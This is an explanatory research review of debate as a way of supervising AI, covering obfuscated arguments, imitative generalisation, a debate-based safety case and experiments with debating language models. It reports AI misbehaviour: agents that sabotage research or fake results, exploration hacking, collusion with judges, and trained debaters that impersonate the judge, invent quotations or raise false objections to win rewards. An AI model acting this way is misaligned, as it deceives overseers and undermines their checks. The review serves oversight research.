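"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" concluded that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough for debate to verify. To supervise AI systems that make such decisions, people would need either a kind of argument in which debaters reliably find flaws, or a reason to trust what a model has learned from data without debating every case. The post mentions imitative generalisation, or "learning the prior", as an idea under consideration for building that trust.

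### Choosing between rules that fit the data

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version of Christiano's idea using photos of dogs. Every husky in a labelled set of photos, D, is standing on snow, but some huskies in an unlabelled set, D′, are on grass. A neural network trained on D might learn that a husky is a fluffy, wolf-like dog, or that it is any dog in a photo whose bottom half is mostly white. Both rules fit D equally well, so ordinary training may produce the wrong one. A person would find the rule about snow absurd, even without knowing what a husky looks like.

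Imitative generalisation uses this human sense of what is plausible. It searches for a text z, containing instructions for labelling the photos, that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the photos x in D and their labels y. P(z) is the prior, the probability a person gives the instructions before looking at D. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who follows the instructions gives to the correct label. Nobody could rate every candidate text by hand, so models learn to predict both numbers from a sample of human ratings. People also find it hard to state such probabilities, so in practice they would compare two texts and say which is more plausible.

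Suppose D has 1,000 photos, 50 of them of huskies. People who follow the wolf description or the snow rule give the correct label a 90% probability on every photo. People who are told that huskies are small dogs with short legs do equally well on the other breeds, but give the correct label only 10% on the husky photos. The scores below use natural logarithms and made-up priors.

| What the text says a husky is | Prior | log P(z) | Fit to D | Total |
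|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −105.4 | −110.0 |
| Any dog in a photo with a white bottom half | 1 in a million | −13.8 | −105.4 | −119.2 |
| A small dog with short legs | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −215.2 | −219.8 |

The wolf description wins. The short-legged dog doesn't fit the photos, and the snow rule loses only because people find it implausible.

People then use the winning text to label a sample of photos from D′, and a new model learns from those labels to predict how people would label the rest. The model doesn't have to generalize from photos with snow to photos with grass by itself, because the people who labelled the sample have already done so.

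In AI oversight, D would be questions that people can answer and D′ the questions they care about but can't answer. A model trained only on D may learn to give the answers a person would give, even when it has learned enough to give better ones. The text z is meant to put what the model has learned into a form that people can use. In the pipe problem that Barnes could not solve, z might include the advice that arguments from energy are more reliable than arguments from pressure. This advice would be included because it helps people get the right answers to problems that others had already solved, so nobody would have to derive it from first principles.

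In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo asked how imitative generalisation differs from training a model to make predictions and explain them, with a penalty for explanations that "sound fishy". Barnes replied that nothing in Ngo's alternative would force the explanation to match the model's real reasoning. In imitative generalisation, the text has to be good enough for people to make accurate predictions with it.

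### When the text is too long to judge

Instructions for recognising dog breeds might fit on a few pages. Writing down everything an image model has learned would take far more, and some of it may be impossible to put into words. Barnes gives the example of a blind person labelling photos from written instructions, who would have to calculate pixel by pixel just to find the edges of objects.

She suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then run the network without having to follow every calculation. But the notes may be wrong, and a wrong note doesn't make the network fit D any worse. If a note called the network's snow detector a husky detector, someone would have to notice that it responds to snow and ignores ears, tails and fur. Barnes says it is unclear whether any set of notes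 would let people use everything a network has learned, especially on subjects such as protein folding, where human vision doesn't help.

If z is too large for a person to take in, Barnes proposed using debate or a related method, amplification, to help people find the relevant parts and judge them. The debaters would then argue about whether z is plausible, and could obfuscate that argument too. Ngo objected that z would consist of many claims about the world, any of which might interact with any other, and said he had no idea how to assign a prior to all of them together, "even in theory". Barnes answered that people would only have to judge, with AI help, whether a change to z made it more or less plausible. She wasn't sure how serious the obstacle was.

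Flaws are easy to hide in the interactions between claims. A text with 1,000 claims contains 499,500 pairs, and one contradictory pair could be enough to make the text unacceptable. Alice can divide the pairs into groups and say that each group is consistent. Bob may know that the text is wrong somewhere, because it implies something absurd, without knowing which claims conflict. He then has to guess which group to dispute.

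The labels in D protect against only some of these flaws. They expose a text that gives wrong answers about D, but the snow rule's answers about D were right. Humans excluded it only because they judged it implausible, and an obfuscated argument about z would interfere with that judgement.

Imitative generalisation could still greatly extend what debate can handle. Without it, Barnes says, when an answer depends on patterns in a large dataset, supervisors must either have the system go through the dataset again for every such question, refuse to trust the answer, or hope that it is right. She thinks debate alone could match the two methods combined only if its argument trees included subtrees as large as the entire training dataset. For example, if a diagnosis depends on patterns in ten million patient records, a debate about any one patient could lead back to all ten million. With imitative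 generalisation, the records are needed only once, to choose z. Barnes calls the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

### Amplification has the same problem

Iterated amplification answers a hard question without a debate opponent. A person splits the question into subquestions, gives them to copies of a model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person can ask this improved model harder subquestions. After six rounds with ten subquestions each, a single answer may depend on a million simple ones that nobody has written out.

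In a reply to a reader of the 2020 report, Barnes argued briefly that this method is vulnerable too. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a set of subquestions that includes some the model can't answer. Unless people expand the whole tree of subquestions, they can't always tell a tree that uses such questions and reaches a wrong answer from a good tree that reaches the right one.

The RSA-2048 example also applies here. The person could divide the numbers up to its square root into 1,000 intervals, each about equally likely to contain the factor, and ask the model whether each interval does, instead of having it run a primality test. The model's best guess is always "no", which is right for 999 of the 1,000 intervals. Together, these answers imply that RSA-2048 has no factors, yet anyone who checked a few intervals would almost certainly find the model's answers correct.

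The model could avoid this by answering "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. The person would then have to find other subquestions and give up on honest trees that rely on many slightly uncertain answers. A judge in a debate faces the same trade-off.

Amplification has no opposing debaters, so nobody gains by choosing unanswerable subquestions to win, and obfuscation may arise less often than in debate. It could still arise by accident, or because a model that helps choose the subquestions benefits from a particular answer, and there would be no opponent with a reason to object. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list amplification among the oversight methods in which obfuscated arguments occur, but it is not known how often they would occur there.

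### Formal proofs for some claims, debate for others

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also raise the possibility of using different methods for different kinds of claims. Debaters would have to prove every mathematical subclaim in Lean, so that a computer could check it, and would use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence, such as most scientific findings. The researchers call it an "optimistic hope" that all relevant problems fall into one of these two classes.

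Formal proof suits mathematics because a proof checker can handle fragile arguments. It checks every step, so it catches a single error among a million.

Formal verification requires the debater to write out the whole proof, as in doubly-efficient debate. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. A proof that a program meets its specification is of little use if the specification leaves out the dangerous case.

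Many important claims belong to neither class. "This code gives the AI system no way to copy itself to another computer" depends on every part of the code, so a single flaw makes it false. But it also depends on how the hardware behaves and what people might do, which is hard to state in Lean. Barnes's physics arguments were also fragile and had informal steps. A protocol that requires stability would reject them. Li and colleagues conclude from their lower bound that researchers can extend debate to more problems only if they stop treating human judgement as a black box.

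Formal proof might still help with part of such a claim. Suppose the claim depends on ten subclaims that must all be true, which gives a stability bound ρ of 10. If a computer can prove eight of them, only two can still be wrong, and ρ falls to 2. If debaters could do this at each of six levels, random search would need on the order of 2⁶ = 64 debates, instead of a million, to catch a lie. The division would be useful even without a clean split between the two classes, as long as debaters could formalise most of the fragile steps. For the rest, Alice would have to write out the full argument, defend a weaker claim or go without a verdict.

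### A safety case that depends on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out what a developer would need besides a good protocol. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They consider an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own research and worries that the agent might sabotage the work, for example by faking results.

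The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. The developer then has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to the best play that the rules allow.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
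3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The protocol has to support the claim that good play leads to correct answers. People can't check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process, M, which expands the entire argument tree and has a simulated human judge examine every path. The developer has to show that M is nearly always right and that debate gives nearly the same answers as M. Obfuscated arguments could make debate and M disagree, because M would reach the false leaf and a debate probably wouldn't. Buhl and colleagues planned to use prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished.

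If the protocol failed to prevent obfuscation, most of the safety case would fail. Training would reward the agent for obfuscating, and continued training during deployment would reinforce this, so an agent that played the game better could be wrong more often. The calculation of possible harm would also lose its main input, the error rate. With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 actions, the agent takes ten bad actions on average, which may be tolerable if sabotage requires fifty. With an error rate of 10%, it takes a hundred.

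An obfuscated argument would also defeat the final check on the paper. Buhl and colleagues propose debating the paper n times and using it only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of exposing a false paper, the paper would pass all ten of ten debates about once in a thousand times. If an obfuscated argument reduced that chance to one in a million, ten debates would expose the paper only about once in 100,000 times.

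A failure of stability is less dangerous, because Buhl and colleagues expect the protocol to return no answer for an unstable argument. Their final check could have this problem, since one of the questions they suggest is "are there untrue claims in this paper?" If the paper makes 200 claims, a "no" requires all 200 to be true, so a protocol that accepted only stable arguments would reject an honest "no". Debating each claim separately would avoid the problem at the top level, but would take 200 times as many debates.

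### What else the safety case needs

A sound protocol works only if the debaters try to win. A model could deliberately avoid some strong moves during training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For instance, Bob might never use a good counterargument that he wants to hide. Buhl and colleagues therefore require evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. One of their ideas is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward hardly falls, they would take this as evidence that she had not been exploration hacking. They say that nobody yet knows how to robustly guarantee this, and call it a major gap.

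The judge also has to be good enough. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the agent would learn to exploit systematic ones. The sketch uses a model that imitates human judges, so the developer has to show that people judge well, and that the model imitates them faithfully and doesn't collude with the agent.

The setting must also be low-stakes, meaning that a few wrong decisions can't do much damage before the next round of training. Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as if the agent had chosen it to do the most harm. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from building up sabotage over many papers. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model. The argument doesn't work for uses in which one mistake could be catastrophic, and the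 researchers offer only early ideas for extending it.

Buhl and colleagues expect their argument to carry over to better protocols, so a developer could now consider the one by Li and colleagues. A short script can play Bob in that protocol, so only Alice could deliberately underperform. The developer would still need good judges, a low-stakes setting and stable arguments.

A better protocol also wouldn't help with knowledge that has no step-by-step justification. Buhl and colleagues think this could be a particular problem in AI research, the field their agent works in, because researchers often choose between plans by taste and may struggle to defend their choice by deduction.

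## What debates between language models show

The concern about obfuscated arguments rests on theory and a few debates between people. Language models can now play every role in a debate, so researchers could test whether trained debaters produce such arguments, whether judges accept them, and whether the newer protocols help. Most experiments so far have studied a different problem, how easily debaters can mislead a judge.

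### Obfuscation and judge hacking

Suppose Alice's program has a bug in one of its ten functions. Bob finds the bug and gives an input on which the function returns the wrong value, but the judge sides with Alice because she sounds more confident. A more careful judge would have run the function and ruled for Bob. This is judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors. Bob can also hack the judge, by persuading the judge that a correct program has a bug.

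When an argument is obfuscated, the opposing debater can tell that it is wrong but can't identify the flawed step, so he can't show the error to even the most careful judge.

An experimenter can separate the two problems by telling Bob where the flaw is and running the debate again. If the judge then rules correctly, the difficulty was in finding the flaw; otherwise, it lies with the judge.

Most researchers record only whether the judge reached the right verdict, which isn't enough data to study obfuscated arguments. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write arguments about whether 648 programs worked, and asked programmers to review them. In 323 of the 648 cases, the argument reached the right verdict but the programmers found problems in it. A judge who accepted those 323 arguments would have been right about every program while often believing something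 false about the code.

### What a critic adds for a weak judge

In most early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a long story and showed the judge only the passages they quoted. Judges did better after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on the same kind of task. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added mathematics, code and logic, where debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller. These tasks hardly test long argument trees, because one good quotation can settle a dispute about a story. The debates in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress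 Update* had no tree, only a single transcript for the judge to read, and the researchers accepted that this might make some questions impossible to resolve.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see all the information. A model called the proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues alone. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids.

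The table shows how often each model could solve the problems by itself and how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so approving every solution results in a low score.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
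| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. The first gain depends partly on the judge's instructions, and fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues simplified them. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct ones as before.

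Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the correct verdicts they reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. This explanation is tentative because the study covered only five pairs of models. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, a June 2026 rewrite of the findings, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal emphasise whether the judge is above a certain level of capability.

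Rebuttals made almost no difference. On the three pairs where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. The critic usually either had a checkable objection at the start or never found one, so these debates did not need the repeated splitting of claims that makes obfuscation possible.

The critics' own mistakes were mostly failures to object to wrong solutions. Some of those solutions may have contained flaws that neither model could find. But a critic who thinks a wrong solution is right differs from Bob, who knows that Alice is wrong and can't show where. Elasky and colleagues say that the obfuscated arguments problem "does not directly apply" to their protocol. It would be safer to say that they didn't measure it, since a long program can contain a bug that no one can find, even in a debate with a single critique.

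A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge* objected that a critic that is free to agree with the proposer "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and said researchers need to test adversarial debaters. The objection matters for obfuscation because neither model had been trained to win. The proposers made honest mistakes and had not been rewarded for making them hard to find.

A model told to defend a wrong answer is more adversarial, but still not much like Alice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes two such tests, in which a second model questioned the defender and rejected most of the wrong answers. The defender had to justify an answer it had been assigned, and it had not been trained to argue convincingly.

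Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between a weaker overseer and a stronger system grows. They compared debate with three other oversight games, including one about finding backdoors in code. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but the rate fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger. More obfuscation would cause such a decline, but so would more persuasive debaters or judges who can no longer follow the argument.

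### What debaters learn when they are rewarded for winning

The recipe for obfuscation gives Alice an advantage, so the best place to look for it is in debaters trained on their wins and losses. Training large models this way is expensive. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitate this training by generating many answers and selecting the ones a judge prefers.

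For each problem, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost around $500. A weaker model then scored every line of debate. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best and one draws n of them at random, with replacement, and keeps the best, the solution with rank r is chosen with probability

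(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that nothing better than the solution was drawn, and the second is the chance that everything drawn was worse. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite is chosen 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. Raising n therefore has an effect similar to further training, and the researchers can raise it separately for the proposer, the critic and the rebuttals.

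The experiment covered 28 problems. On programming problems, when the solutions the judge rated highest were selected, the proposer won more often but was correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming problems and grid puzzles, but reduced it on proofs written in Lean. Selecting the most effective critiques made essentially no difference on any of the three types of problem, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

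Gould and colleagues turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. The critic therefore had to look for the flaw in front of the judge, and often announced several false ones before it found the real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust it. This resembles Bob's position in an obfuscated debate, but the cause is different, because time to think before speaking would probably have solved the critic's problem.

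In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model changes in response to rewards. The model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, judged whether each final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob received the rest.

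When Alice trained with no opponent, her reward rose while her accuracy fell. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training she did this in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

Bob prevented most of this. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Her peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The more useful result may be that her accuracy didn't collapse afterwards, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

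Bob hacked the judge as well. In early trials he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, until Kenton and colleagues limited his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They also tried a weakened judge that had no private reasoning and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to the level she had reached with the normal judge.

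The judge could have exposed an invented quotation by checking the solution, so these are clear cases of judge hacking. They may also explain why rebuttals helped here but not in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where the critics were untrained and rarely made up objections.

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems at about the same time. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's answers improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both can happen because training still favours correct answers as long as they win more often than wrong ones. Suppose Bob's bluffs reduce Alice's chance of winning from 90% to 30% when she is right and from 50% to 10% when she is wrong. The judge has become much worse at recognising correct answers, but Alice still wins more often when she is right. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the model in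 this experiment could already solve most of the problems, so it had less to learn by honest means.

### Whether these debaters obfuscate

Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, sometimes revealing this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, reaching about the same peak accuracy in debate as an Alice who had not been given it. For most of these problems, Alice could win more easily by finding the right answer than by hiding a flaw in a wrong one.

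This is encouraging, but the model could learn to solve about three quarters of the problems, and the incentive to obfuscate is strongest on questions where Alice can't find the right answer and still has to defend one. In a general review of her behaviour, the researchers found that her late solutions in debates on the remaining quarter skipped steps and occasionally declared the problem flawed. They didn't check whether she or Bob could have located the mistakes.

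Another of their experiments is closer to Bob's situation. They used the true answers to set the critic's rewards but didn't show it those answers. The critic learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the critic failed to convince the judge because the judge was too stubborn or its votes were too noisy. But the critic may instead have detected that the solution was wrong without being able to identify the faulty step, as happened to Barnes in the debate about water pipes. Telling the critic which step was wrong would show which explanation is right. If the critic could then convince the judge, the problem was that it hadn't identified the step.

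The rules of these debates also make obfuscation harder to study. Alice's solution has no word limit, but Bob may have only 100 words to explain a subtle error. The judge rules only on the final answer, and a flawed solution can still reach the right one. So even after Bob finds a real flaw, the judge may need to solve the problem from scratch, which debate was supposed to avoid.

### The attempt at prover-estimator debate

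Guan and Hou appear to have carried out the only published test of prover-estimator debate with language models. They used questions about long stories and started with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, then tried three- and eight-billion-parameter versions. Larger models from OpenAI and Google judged the final subclaims by majority vote.

The estimator in the smallest version was right about 60% of the time and showed no steady improvement. The prover barely changed from its starting model, and its average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave all the subclaims a probability near 50%, even though it had access to the story.

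Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't translate into something models can learn by ordinary training. They say scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but their results don't establish this. The theorem applies only if the subclaims settle the main claim under an agreed rule, and these models often couldn't produce such subclaims. They also list small models, shallow trees and unreliable rewards among the likely causes. Training the largest version for 120 rounds took four days, so they couldn't easily try a much bigger one.

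Their reward scheme also differs from the theory. They trained the estimator to match the judging models' answers to individual subclaims. In the theory, nobody has those answers, and Bob learns from a zero-sum reward in which he loses whatever Alice gains. They also let Bob give each subclaim a separate probability, without the joint distribution that protects him when he doesn't know where the flaw is.

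The experiment therefore gives a reason to doubt that small models can learn this game, but no evidence about whether the game prevents obfuscation. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they had no set of arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. No one seems to have tested Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol with language models yet.

### How to test for obfuscation directly

No published experiment appears to have tested whether models can build arguments with flaws that neither debater can find. Such a test needs false claims for which the experimenters, but not the debaters, know where the argument's flaw is.

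Recchia and colleagues have collected material that could serve as a starting point. For 325 programming problems, they had GPT-4 insert a bug into a correct program, ran the program to confirm that it failed, and kept only cases in which GPT-4 didn't notice the bug when asked whether the program worked. They also collected 191 science questions with deceptive solutions. Experts, most of them with doctorates, reviewed these solutions, made many of the errors subtler, and marked the step containing the first error. Today's models would probably find many of these flaws, so experimenters would have to use weaker debaters or repeat the procedure with newer models and longer arguments.

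The experimenters would first arrange each argument as a tree. A tree with three levels and five subclaims per step has 125 leaves, few enough for people to check them all. They would then tell fresh copies of both debaters that the main claim is false and ask them many times which subclaim is to blame. A copy guessing at random would pick the right one 20% of the time. If Bob did no better than that at each level, he would reach the flaw in about 8 of 1,000 debates. If he picked correctly 80% of the time, he would reach it in about 512. Even a modest experiment could distinguish these two cases.

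The experimenters should pair every false claim with a true one that has an argument of the same length and style, so that the judge can't do well just by rejecting every complicated argument. They would run each debate twice, once with Bob working unaided and once after telling him where the flaw is. When the judge gets the first debate wrong, the likely explanation depends on two observations.

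| Can copies of the debaters find the flaw? | Is the judge right once Bob knows where it is? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | obfuscation |
| yes | yes | Bob debated badly |
| yes | no | judge hacking, or a judge who can't assess the flaw |
| no | no | both obfuscation and a judging problem |

The judge also needs a separate test on single leaves. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' assessments varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable. If assessments of single leaves were as unreliable here, a debate could fail even when Bob had led the judge to the false leaf.

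This would show whether unfindable flaws defeat a debate, but not whether training produces them. To test that, experimenters would reward Alice for winning and regularly repeat the search for flaws, using the false claims she chose to defend and her arguments for them. If she won more often while copies of the debaters found the flaws in her arguments less often, she would be learning to obfuscate. If they found the flaws as easily as before but the judge made more mistakes, she would be learning to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Giving Bob more time to think would show whether the flaws were impossible for him to find or only took longer.

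Experimenters could use the same trees to compare protocols. Suppose half of the trees need all five subclaims to be true at every step and the other half need only a majority, with Alice claiming that all five are true. The stability bound ρ is 5 for the first kind and 5/3 for the second. Li and colleagues' protocol should catch at least 0.8% of lies in the first kind and 21.6% in the second. Prover-estimator debate should give a dishonest Alice almost no reward on either kind, but it may also give an honest Alice very little on the first. Experimenters would therefore have to count both the false claims that win and the true claims that lose.

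Guan and Hou recommend testing obfuscation only after the debaters have learned to split claims sensibly and estimate probabilities well. That order is reasonable for the experiments that involve training, but the search for flaws and the paired debates need only existing models and instructions, so researchers could run them first.
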